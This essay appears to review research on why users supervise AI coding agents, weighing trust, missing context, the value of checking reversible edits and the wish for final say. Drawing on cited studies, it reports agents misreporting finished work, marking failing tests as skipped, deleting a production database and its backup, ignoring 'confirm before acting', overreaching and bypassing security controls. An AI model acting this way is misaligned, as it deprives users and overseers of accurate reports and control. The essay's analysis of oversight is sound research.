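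Trust probably does grow with use, and these rival explanations don't rule that out. But distrust would have trouble explaining the supervision that remains. Just under 60% of sessions at the 750 mark still didn't use full auto-approve. With about ten actions per instruction, and at least one instruction per session, a typical user at that point has had the agent take some 7,500 actions. Many of those were only reads and searches, and she won't have looked at them all. Still, if she has the wrong idea of how often its edits fail, it isn't for lack of opportunity to learn. (The remaining sessions may also involve less checking than the number suggests, since a user can let many types of action through and keep prompts for a few.)

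Seeing an agent's record doesn't always correct distrust. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after they saw it make mistakes, even when it continued to outperform humans. A developer who remembers one bad deletion better than a thousand good edits could stay too pessimistic for a long time. If this effect were dominant among people who keep using Claude Code, auto-approval would presumably fall with experience, and it doesn't. But the effect may have led some people to stop using it, in which case they are missing from the later part of the curve.

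### Believed and actual error rates

None of these studies compares the error rates users think agents have with measured ones, so none can show that people supervise out of distrust. Wheeler and colleagues asked about trust in imaginary agents, which have no error rate. Anthropic recorded what users did but not what they believed. Shao and colleagues compared workers' beliefs with expert opinion.

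A study that Wheeler and colleagues cite comes closer. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent as a daily assistant for tasks such as booking flights and making online payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected how much people trusted the agent and how well calibrated that trust was. Calibration, the match between trust and performance, is the right thing to study. But a mismatch over flights and payments wouldn't tell us whether people overestimate errors in small edits they can undo.

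Anthropic argues from its usage data that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that the existing models could already have worked alone for longer than users let them. Anthropic also cites METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

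The gap between METR's estimate and how long the agent runs in practice is an argument that users are too cautious, but it's weak evidence that they distrust the agent. METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate in tests without real-world consequences, and a user who expects half of such tasks to fail has good reason to supervise them. Anthropic also notes that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure measures how long a task would take a human, not how long the agent runs. The longest turns may have grown because users took on more ambitious projects or because the product improved, and they have become somewhat shorter since mid-January. The median turn, which is closer in size to a one-line edit, barely changed.

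Anthropic reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, by Claude's own classification, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff stepped in less as the agent improved, so their supervision seems to have responded to its real performance. This doesn't show that they judged that performance correctly, because a user who always thinks the agent errs twice as often as it does would also step in less as it improved.

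## Do people supervise because they know things the agent does not?

A person can trust an agent's abilities completely and still have a reason to check its next action, because her instruction may have left something out. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to file a signed contract with the client's other papers. The agent finds a folder on the shared drive with the client's name and 40 earlier contracts, and proposes to put the new one there. But the team stopped using that folder in March, when it started filing by project, and never deleted it. A capable new colleague would probably make the same mistake.

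Instructions can leave out deadlines and preferences as well as local conventions like this one. An agent that doesn't know about a noon deadline may spend the morning polishing a report the client needed in rough form. An agent that doesn't know its user's preferences may book an otherwise good flight at an hour the user hates.

Moving the contract to the project folder would take a few seconds, but the manager sees only that the agent has filed it. A colleague who looks in that folder months later may conclude that the client never signed.

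An approval prompt that shows the destination gives the manager a chance to refuse and to explain why. If she only presses "deny", the agent learns that something about the action was wrong, but its next guess may be no better. If she adds that the team now files by project, the agent can find the right folder and, if it remembers what she said, file the next fifty contracts correctly. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach, which a plain "deny" doesn't do.

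### Why users interrupt and why the agent stops

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users most often stepped in to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Users also interrupted because they had received enough help to carry on by themselves (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying (7%), or changed the requirements partway through (5%).

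Claude sorted the interruptions into groups, and the researchers then merged and renamed some of the groups. The five published reasons cover only 68% of the interruptions. The largest group, at 32%, combines supplying missing context with correcting errors. Telling the agent about a new filing system supplies context, but telling it that it edited the wrong file may only correct an error. Missing context could therefore account for between almost none and 32% of the interruptions, or up to 37% if changed requirements also count as context.

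Interruptions are also fairly rare. Experienced users interrupt around 9% of turns, so if their reasons are like everyone else's, they interrupt to add context or correct something in about 3% of turns. This figure doesn't measure how often the agent lacks information, because users can also supply it in their next instruction. People may also interrupt for a different reason than the one that made them watch. A developer might watch for bugs, then interrupt because the agent is about to break a naming rule she forgot to mention.

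Claude Code also stops on its own, and these stops are more clearly linked to missing information. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons were to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%), to ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and to get approval before acting (11%). So up to 81% of the stops were attempts to get something the agent lacked. Some of what it lacked may not have mattered much. For example, a user asked to choose between two ways of storing dates may have no preference and pick the first.

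Many developers want this kind of pause. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted agents to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. But ambiguity doesn't explain why anyone would check an edit when the instruction was clear. The same survey found that developers intervene mainly when an agent departs from the intent, scope or direction of the task. That could happen because the developer briefed the agent badly or the agent ignored a good briefing.

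### Missing facts and ignored facts

One way to distinguish correcting an agent from giving it missing context is to check whether it already had the information it needed. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes one in which a user asked for an update to a README file, the document that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, and the user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. The repeated request contained no new information, so the user was correcting the agent, not supplying missing context.

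Published categories don't always separate cases where the agent lacked information from cases where it failed to use information it had. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) distinguishes error correction from "preference misalignment", which it says often results from incomplete or underspecified instructions. Yet one of its examples of misalignment is an agent that overlooks the user's stated $100 price limit for shoes. If the agent had the limit and ignored it, better instructions would not have helped.

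*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions and found that 4.30% of the misalignment it recorded consisted of agents losing track of earlier constraints or decisions, for example by deleting something the developer had asked them to keep. In these cases the user does know something the agent doesn't, but only because the agent failed to retain it.

Overreach, where an agent does more than the user asked, makes up 10.20% of the misalignment and is harder to classify. Some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it. The developers may never have told them to leave the code alone, but most people wouldn't expect to have to say that to a colleague, so it seems more natural to call this an error than an incomplete instruction.

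*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports a cleaner count from a much smaller project, in which a group of agents translated six programs from one programming language to another. People intervened 29 times, for roughly five minutes each, and they provided context or decisions about twice as often as they corrected the agents. Ten interventions clarified the task, three settled design choices the agents could not resolve, and six corrected misbehaviour, as when an agent removed 21 tests it should have updated.

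However, the agents raised 125 issues, and another agent, acting on the user's behalf, resolved 96 of them (77%), including common problems such as mismatched output formats and temporary technical faults. Only the 29 it couldn't resolve reached a person, so questions that only the user could answer were bound to be overrepresented among them. Most of the agents' requests for help in this project didn't require anything that only a person knew.

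### Supervision by people with nothing to add

If people supervise mainly to supply information, they should have little reason to step in when the agent has the same information. The daily-assistant experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes close to this situation, although that wasn't its purpose. Its 248 participants did six tasks, such as setting alarms and planning a trip, with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

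The participants worked from written task descriptions that the agent also had. A participant might know that the alarm should ring at 7:30 on weekdays, but only from the description. Even so, 104 of the 121 participants who could edit plans changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did so at least once.

Participants' changes often made the results worse. The agent's plan for the alarms was already correct, and the agent completed the task correctly 95% of the time without user involvement. When participants could edit the plan, the success rate fell to 75%, or to 82% if they could also change the actions. (For a correct action, the formula for the value of a check counts only the time the check takes, not this harm.) Participants did improve some results. In a task about a trip to Japan, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the description, and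 letting participants change its actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. They caught the error by rereading instructions the agent had already received.

He et al. found that involvement had no significant overall effect on how much participants trusted the agent, or on how well their trust matched its results. So being involved did not teach people when to leave the agent alone.

People therefore do step in when they have no private knowledge to contribute. But this is poor evidence of how they would behave by choice, because the researchers presented them with the editing tools and paid a small bonus for every good plan and correct result. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, and a current agent would probably make fewer errors for users to find.

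### Preferences that an agent could learn

Missing context should become less of a reason to supervise as an agent learns more about its user. How quickly that happens depends on whether the user's decisions follow a pattern. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied decisions about which personal data an agent may share in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the US to each answer 20 permission questions from an imagined personal assistant. Participants could choose to always share, share this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or always refuse.

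Participants chose "always share" in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2% of decisions about finance. Their answers also varied within a single area. In travel planning, they chose "always share" 43.9% of the time for a calendar but only 17.8% of the time for cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. Across all areas, participants chose to always share in 33.8% of decisions and to always refuse in 10.7%. In the remaining decisions, more than half of the total, they wanted the agent to ask again.

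Many of these answers were predictable, though. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and about as many did so for smart homes. In shopping, finance and travel, 32% to 44% did. A model without access to a participant's earlier decisions predicted the next one with 66.9% accuracy. Adding a history of one to four queries improved accuracy by 10.8%, and the full version of the model reached 85.1%.

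An agent could therefore learn much of what these participants knew from a few answers, or from other people's decisions. But 85% accuracy is too low for it to send passport scans without asking. That accuracy might be good enough for choosing between two folders, if the user is likely to notice a mistake.

The wish to be asked again may be weak evidence about one-line edits, because nobody can take back data once another company has it. The researchers also began by asking participants about their privacy concerns and warning them that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data. Decisions about entertainment are closer to the routine case, and most answers to those meant the agent would not ask again. Participants also didn't always know better than the agent. When it requested data that they wrongly believed the task required, they agreed 78% of the time.

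### Agents with a memory

The obvious test would be to give an agent a lasting memory of its user's conventions and see whether the user checks fewer of its actions. Several projects from 2026 build such memories, but they don't measure whether users check less.

The largest experiment is by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*. They had 132 people build two web applications with a coding agent, in two sessions each. A third used an agent that updated its memory automatically, and another third shared plain text files of notes with their agent. The rest used MemoSync, in which the agent proposes facts to remember and the user approves, edits or rejects them. The user can also see which facts the agent is about to use and whether it followed them.

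The match between what the agent had stored and what participants wanted it to remember was 88.0% with MemoSync, 77.6% with the automatic memory and 66.2% with the text files. MemoSync users also produced better applications. But they performed substantially more acts of monitoring and control than the other groups, although they didn't report a heavier workload.

This result does not necessarily contradict the explanation, even though the users with the best-informed agent supervised most. Zhang and colleagues counted actions such as opening the memory panel and approving a proposed memory, many of which MemoSync prompts users to take by design. They did not count how often participants checked the agent's edits to the code. Some users may have reviewed a rule once instead of reviewing every edit it applies to.

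The same researchers also interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. Ten inspected the agent's code only when a result was wrong, even though all 12 complained that they couldn't see which remembered facts the agent was acting on. Doubts about what the agent knew were evidently not enough to make these developers read every edit. Seven had asked an agent to repeat back what it remembered, and one developer described an agent that apologized for ignoring a rule and then broke it again. Giving an agent context may therefore create a new need to check whether it has kept that context and is using it.

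An agent may also remember a user's conventions but forget that she doesn't want to be asked about them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents follow people's preferences about how and when to contact them. Three memory systems got these preferences right about 50% of the time, no better than having no memory. In earlier tests, similar systems could answer most questions about preferences for content. In one case, the system had stored the user's objection to being contacted but did not retrieve it when the agent was deciding whether to contact the user. A user with such an agent could keep seeing prompts long after she had told it everything it needed.

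*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent designed to avoid this. It learns when to consult a developer from her approvals, rejections and corrections. Its designers have not yet run a user study to test whether developers intervene less. Learning from approvals is also risky because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, a user may approve repeatedly out of fatigue rather than a stable preference.

### Simple tasks and vague requests

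If people supervised agents mainly because the agents lack context, they should be most involved in complex tasks, which usually leave more questions open. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that users also interrupt it more often on complex tasks. But in the company's API sample, human involvement was more common on simple tasks (87%) than on complex ones (67%), which seems to be evidence against the explanation.

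However, the API figures are shares of tool calls, and a long task can need more information in total but less per call. Suppose that correcting a label takes three calls and depends on one fact the user hasn't mentioned, while writing a compiler takes 300 calls and depends on 20. If a person is involved only in the calls where she supplies a fact, she will be involved in a third of the calls for the label and about 7% of those for the compiler. Missing context could therefore produce a gap in the direction Anthropic observed. But any other reason for involving a person a few times per task could do the same, so this arithmetic shows that the explanation is possible but gives it little support.

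Simple requests might also be the least specified. People may write a page of requirements for a compiler and five words for a label, trusting the agent to fill in the rest. None of these studies measures how much the requests leave out. The agent doesn't often ask about short requests, but this doesn't show that they are complete, because an agent can ask only about gaps it detects. An agent that finds a folder with the client's name on it won't notice that anything is missing. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

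There is some evidence that people who give better instructions let the agent do more before they step in again. In its later study of Claude Code, Anthropic had Claude rate users' expertise in the task, partly by how precisely they framed their directions. A novice's instruction typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. Much of this difference seems to come from the kinds of work experts do. After adjusting for factors such as the task's type and value, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more for an expert than for a novice.

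This fits the idea that a good briefing replaces some later supervision. But the rating also partly depended on what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it, so the experts were still supervising the agent. The count of actions per instruction also doesn't show how many of those actions the user approved individually.

Fixing the misspelled label takes less briefing than most tasks, because an instruction that gives the correct spelling contains nearly everything the agent needs to know. Unless the developer knows of a rule like the legal department's fixed wording, or expects that seeing the edit will remind her of one, she has nothing to add when the prompt appears. If she still reads the two lines, she probably has another reason.

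## Is checking a reversible action worth the effort?

A developer who trusts her agent and has told it everything it needs may still read a two-line edit out of reasonable caution, because an error can waste her time even if she can restore the old version from Git.

### What an undo doesn't cover

Git can restore an old line only after somebody notices that the new one is wrong, and an agent's account of its work is unreliable. In 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the agent misreported what it had done, typically by claiming success too early. Some agents said a feature worked, and the developer replied that it still failed. Those developers found out quickly because they tried the feature, but a developer who relies on the agent's report may not find out until a customer complains.

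Meanwhile, later work may depend on the error. Suppose an agent gives a database field the wrong name on Monday and has written ten functions that use it by Thursday. Restoring Monday's line would break all ten. In the earlier example, an undo took five minutes and a check was worth about 30 seconds. If the later work makes the undo take half an hour, the check is worth 70 seconds.

Problems seem to persist in real projects. After a session with visible misalignment, the next session in the same project also had visible misalignment 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Old errors may be causing new ones, but some projects may also be harder for agents, or some users may complain more.

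Someone also has to undo the action. Only 9.33% of the episodes showed how the problem ended. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed it after the developer objected. In 2.99%, the agent fixed it without being told, and in the rest the developer took over. Each time developers object, they have to write a message, wait for another attempt and check that one too.

Some changes are also less reversible than they look. Git stores only committed work, so it can't restore anything a developer hadn't yet committed. The few episodes of hard-to-reverse damage include an agent rewriting Git history and deleting uncommitted work. Backups can fail too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an agent erased a company's production database along with its backup, which was on the same storage volume.

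Small errors add up over many actions, but so does the time spent checking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits and 0.5% of them are wrong. With the other values from the example, reading every edit would take nearly three hours, catch three of the five errors and save about 50 minutes. With ten times as many edits, the time spent and the time saved would both be ten times as large. A larger number of edits is a reason to check only if the errors compound, as when the agent builds on a wrong field name.

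### Failures that users expect to miss

The most serious errors may also be the hardest to notice. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, posted between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and excluded cases where the agent simply wasn't able to do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They identified 23 kinds of delegation failure in the posts.

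A classifier found 6,623 instances of these failures. The most common were continuing without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan (11.5%), and reporting actions the agent hadn't taken (10.3%). In one case, an agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had left one unchanged.

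These shares don't show how often each failure happens, because people tend to post about what surprises or annoys them. Mittal and colleagues therefore ran a second study in July and August 2026 with 73 experienced users. Each participant read scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced each kind. They also rated each kind from 1 to 5 on how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to keep delegating afterwards.

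Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The failures they considered both severe and hard to catch included taking consequential actions without asking, misreporting completed work, and bypassing security controls, which had the highest average severity, at 4.24.

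This affects the value of a check, because averages don't show whether the errors that do the most damage are also the hardest to notice. In the earlier example, the developer would notice 90% of missed errors and lose two hours to each unnoticed one. Suppose instead that the developer would notice 98% of one half of these errors, which take up 30 minutes each if unnoticed, and 82% of the other half, which take up three and a half hours each. The averages are still 90% and two hours, but a check is now worth about 43 seconds instead of 30.

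However, participants only rated how noticeable they expected a failure to be, and were not tested on whether they would notice it. Some may have rated a failure as severe because they expected to miss it. The correlation is also across different kinds of failure, and many of the severe ones involve security or authority, which have little to do with a misspelled label.

The most common failures were easy to see. Of the participants who rated each kind of failure, 15 of 17 had experienced an agent agreeing with them against the evidence, and 13 of 16 had experienced excessive flattery or apology. Eleven of 17 had seen an agent keep running without making progress, five of 17 had seen one bypass security controls, and one of 14 had seen one expose private information. Participants could report only the failures they noticed, so the figures for hidden failures may be too low.

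Bypassing security controls also reduced willingness to delegate more clearly than other failures did, to an average of 2.14 out of 5. But participants who had experienced a given failure were 0.87 points more willing to keep delegating than those who only thought it plausible, and they rated it 0.60 points less severe. They may have learned that the damage was manageable, or people who suffered worse damage may have stopped using agents and so never joined the study.

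When asked what they would do differently in the long run, participants who had experienced a failure leaned towards better instructions and more manual review, while those who had only imagined one leaned towards changing the agent's permissions. After an agent went beyond the request, one participant discarded all its changes and redid the fix by hand. The participant rated the incident only slightly serious, but now always reads the diff before committing.

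Participants also rated unnecessary requests for permission or input among the least severe scenarios, at 1.93. So an occasional unnecessary request may not bother users much, although a rating of a single scenario doesn't measure the burden of hundreds of requests.

The sample limits how far these results apply. All the participants used agents often, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and two thirds were between 25 and 34. Each failure had only 14 to 17 raters, so the prevalence figures are also very rough. Even if the raters were a random sample of users, a result of five out of 17 would be consistent with a true rate between about 13% and 53%.

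### What makes developers look more closely

If developers check agents' actions because of rational caution, they should look harder at actions that are more likely to be wrong or would do more damage. Salerno and colleagues' study suggests that they do. Of the 115 practitioners surveyed, the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, went on to questions about those requests.

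| Circumstance | Reported response | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Access is read-only | More willing to grant | 98.1% |
| Environment is controlled or isolated | More willing to grant | 82.2% |
| Scope of access is clearly bounded | More willing to grant | 81.3% |
| Request to write, delete or gain privileges | Checks more closely | 76.6% |
| Request to delete files | Less willing to grant | 69.2% |
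| Request does not fit the task | Less willing to grant | 67.3% |
| Request is unexpected | Checks more closely | 63.6% |
| Trust in the tool or vendor | More willing to grant | 57.0% |
| Safeguards constrain risky actions | More willing to grant | 55.1% |
| Blanket permission | Refuses it and prefers to be asked | 22.4% |

More respondents chose conditions that limit damage than chose trust. An agent that can only read files leaves nothing to undo, and one in an isolated environment can do little harm outside it. In the formula, these conditions reduce the harm from an error (r and L). An unexpected or off-task request suggests that the agent has misunderstood, which raises p. Trust still matters to more than half of respondents, but the pattern looks more like weighing consequences than general distrust of agents.

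Respondents' absolute limits show the same pattern. Only 23.4% would never let an agent delete anything, while 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data and 56.1% would never grant full administrative control of the machine. A backup can often restore a deleted file, but nobody can recall leaked data. The interviewee who relied on backups and Git still questioned every deletion request and preferred to carry out justified deletions personally. An agent had once asked them for permission to delete the whole C drive.

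Respondents ticked every statement that applied to them, so the percentages show how many people each circumstance influences, not how strongly. Someone who ticked both read-only access and trust might care far more about trust. The answer "more willing" also doesn't show how willing a person was to begin with. Read-only access might raise the chance of approval from 95% to 99% and an isolated environment from 20% to 80%, yet read-only access would still rank first in the survey.

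Two of the items are also hard to apply to the one-line edit. The 76.6% figure combines writing with deleting and gaining privileges, so it doesn't show how many people look harder at an ordinary edit. The 22.4% who want to be asked each time might be weighing risks, or they might just want to decide for themselves.

### How often agents make mistakes

Recent measurements of p vary widely. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports 0.051 visible breakdowns per user message for command-line agents and 0.132 for agents built into a code editor. If each message led to a single edit, about 5% and 13% of edits would be wrong, respectively. With the example's other values, it would then be worth spending up to 30 seconds on checking a command-line agent's edit and up to 78 seconds on checking an editor agent's.

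But a message to Claude Code sets off about ten actions on average. Dividing the command-line figure by ten gives about 0.5% per action, which makes a check worth only 3 seconds. For the misspelled label, the true figure is probably higher than 0.5%, because the request calls for only one edit, but lower than the undivided figure, because the request is much easier than average.

The breakdown rates exclude errors that developers silently fixed or never noticed. *SWE-chat*, which supplied some of the same sessions, used a broader measure and found a much higher rate, with users correcting the agent, rejecting its output or reporting a failure in 45.7% of turns. One breakdown can provoke several of these objections, and the stricter study discarded 46% of its candidate episodes because the conversation didn't support them. Even if every objection marked a separate error, spreading them over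 ten actions per turn would give an error rate of about 4.6% per action, making a check worth 27 seconds.

Most visible breakdowns did little harm. About 90.5% only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 0.07% (11 of 16,118 episodes) caused damage that was hard to reverse. Combined with the breakdown rates, these shares imply that developers reported actual damage about once in 250 messages to command-line agents and once in 85 messages to agents in editors. These figures are rough, because the model's severity ratings matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

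In the developer's example, however, most of a check's value comes from errors that nobody notices, and a count of complaints can't include those. *SWE-chat* offers indirect evidence that some errors get through. An automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many security problems per committed line in sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code as in code that people wrote themselves. Scanners raise false alarms, and the projects may have differed, but if many of these problems were real, they remained after whatever review the code received.

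The rate of visible breakdowns in agents' work also fell between February 2025 and April 2026, which makes each check less valuable. But broken constraints and misreported work each made up a larger share of those breakdowns. If agents misreport a larger share of their errors, the errors that remain may be harder for users to notice.

Overreach is harder to measure because it depends on how tempting the situation is. Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios with harmless requests and tested agents on them in about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old backup of passwords and keys. A cautious agent would delete only the junk. Three of the four agents also deleted the backup, which was the only copy.

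The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the underlying model. OpenHands, an agent set up to ask before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Removing a passage that spelled out what the user had authorized raised Claude Code's rate from 0% to 17.1% on matched scenarios.

A developer should not expect these rates in ordinary work, because Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a scripted overeager agent fell into traps that a cautious one avoided, and they ran the agents with permission checks turned off. In the real sessions, developers objected to overreach in about four of every 1,000 messages to command-line agents and 15 of every 1,000 to agents in editors. Some of the difference may be due to overreach that developers never saw.

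Asking an agent to check first doesn't always prevent overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it shows the difference between an instruction, which an agent can fail to follow, and an approval prompt, which the surrounding software enforces. It also shows that a user who plans to watch and interrupt may be too late.

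### When checking each step costs too much

Developers can limit the damage from errors without reading every edit. A sandbox restricts which files and network connections an agent can reach, version control makes edits quick to undo, and automated tests catch some errors that the developer would miss. Suppose tests raise a developer's chance of noticing a missed error from 90% to 99%. Each missed error then wastes about 6 minutes on average instead of 16.5. A ten-second check prevents an average of 11 seconds of lost time if 5% of edits are wrong, but only 1 second if 0.5% are.

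Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews potentially harmful actions in the user's place, is based on similar reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project folder skip this review because users can inspect them later through version control. The misspelled label would therefore be changed without a check by the user or the second model beforehand. The second model reviews actions such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project folder.

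Approval prompts are also worth less if the developer catches fewer than the 60% of errors assumed so far. In an Anthropic experiment, testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. At that rate, a check would be worth about 7 seconds even with a 5% error rate.

Checking also delays work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the mode on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The company doesn't describe a randomized comparison, so people who adopt auto mode may already have been more productive. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

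Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap may reflect differences in the work being done. Neither figure is a normal error rate, because the comparison included only flagged sessions. Auto mode also replaces the person with an automated reviewer, so the comparison doesn't support removing checks entirely.

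Reviewing edits in a batch can also take less time than approving them one by one. Thirty approvals at ten seconds each take five minutes, not counting the interruptions. Reading all 30 edits at the end might take two. In a versioned folder, correcting an error soon afterwards takes little more effort than preventing it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of respondents said they manually review an agent's changes, and 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring.

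This case is weaker where the protections have gaps. Tests catch only the errors somebody thought to test for, and agents can interfere with the tests. In one example collected by Mittal and colleagues, a Reddit user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. A sandbox stops an agent from reaching the payroll server, but the agent can still write a wrong rounding rule into the code that developers will later install there.

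The developer Simon Willison argued in March 2026 that coding agents should run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on file and network access, because he trusts those limits more than a model's judgment. He noted that auto mode's default rules let an agent install the software packages a project lists, so they would not protect a user if an attacker had tampered with one of those packages. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

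The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is worth checking. Suppose users notice a wrong label 95% of the time, and it takes a minute to fix but wastes ten minutes if nobody notices. Even if 5% of label edits are wrong and the developer catches 60% of those by checking, each check saves less than 3 seconds on average. A wrong rounding rule might go unnoticed half the time, take an hour to fix, and waste 20 hours of work if nobody notices. With the same 60% catch rate, checking that edit saves nearly two minutes on average even if only 0.5% of such edits are wrong.

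A cautious developer would therefore let most label edits through and read changes to invoice calculations closely. But an agent asked to change a label might also change the calculations, so she has some reason to glance at which file an edit changes before deciding whether to read it.

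## Do people want the final say even when the agent does well?

A developer who is certain an edit is correct may still want the agent to wait for her permission, because she values deciding for herself what happens to her code (v in the formula). Or she may have to answer for the code to a manager or customer, and not want to defend a change she never saw.

### An email sent without asking

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. After each task, they rated the agent and how much they wanted to supervise it on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

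| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first | Wish to verify the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Find the right version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

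Participants wanted the agent to ask first much more for the email than for any other task, and all four differences were statistically significant. They also trusted the agent least with the email, although the difference from schedule planning wasn't significant. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them. When asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 participants mentioned this, and 18 said they had wanted a preview.

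High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. Handing in the wrong version of an assignment could cost a student a grade, yet participants' wish for the agent to ask first was weakest on that task. Pochampally and colleagues classed the task as irreversible, but the agent only named the right file. The student would still have had to take the irreversible step of submitting it.

Pochampally and colleagues call the participants' reaction to the email "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted without authorization even though it did the job competently. They distinguish it from the loss of trust that follows an error, and from "automation surprise", the confusion pilots feel when cockpit automation does something correct but unexpected. A person with delegation regret knows what the agent did and accepts the quality of the work, but wishes it had asked first.

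Most participants rated the email's content as adequate or good. But the email task had the lowest average success rating of the five, so participants may have wanted to approve the email partly out of caution about a weaker result. The averages don't show whether the participants who rated the email lowest were also the ones who most wanted to approve it.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the demand for confirmation is about keeping final authority, not about the agent's competence. One participant had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written and still thought the agent should have stopped for a review, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." This is the best example of someone wanting the final say after giving permission, but the participant's reason is missing context. Reading the draft might have reminded the participant to add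 something that improved the email. Another participant said the agent had done a good job but that sending the email without double-checking was risky, which is caution. Neither comment shows a separate wish for the final say, because neither participant said they would want to approve the email even if they were sure they would change nothing.

For each action, Yan's permission study records whether the assigned task required it and, separately, whether the participant wanted the assistant to do that kind of thing automatically, ask first or never do it. The student who told OpenClaw to send the email had authorized it by the first standard, but OpenClaw should still have asked by the second. Separating the two shows that people can still want to approve an action they have told an assistant to take, but any of the five explanations could account for this.

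Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge several confounds. Every participant did the email task second, so practice or novelty could have affected the ratings. The email was also irreversible, visible to an outsider and socially awkward to get wrong, and the study can't show which of these mattered. Participants were also reacting partly to one version of one agent, which sent emails without a preview. They knew that the email went to a test account and that the documents were made up. The researchers argue that real consequences would have made the objections stronger, which is plausible for an email to a real professor.

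### Weaker demand for approval when an action isn't final

The other four tasks are closer to the one-line edit, and for those, people's average rating of how much they wanted the agent to ask first was below the midpoint of the scale. This limits how general the puzzle is. Many people may not care much about approving routine actions, and may let them through if the product makes that option easy to choose.

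Participants disagreed considerably, though. The spread of the ratings implies that at least three of the 20 chose 4 or 5 for each of these tasks. They also seemed to favor approval more when the question was general. In the final survey, they rated the statement that they preferred to approve important actions 4.60 out of 5 on average, and 13 of the 20 asked for stronger confirmation prompts. A survey that asks people whether they want control over agents may therefore overstate how much control they want over a particular file.

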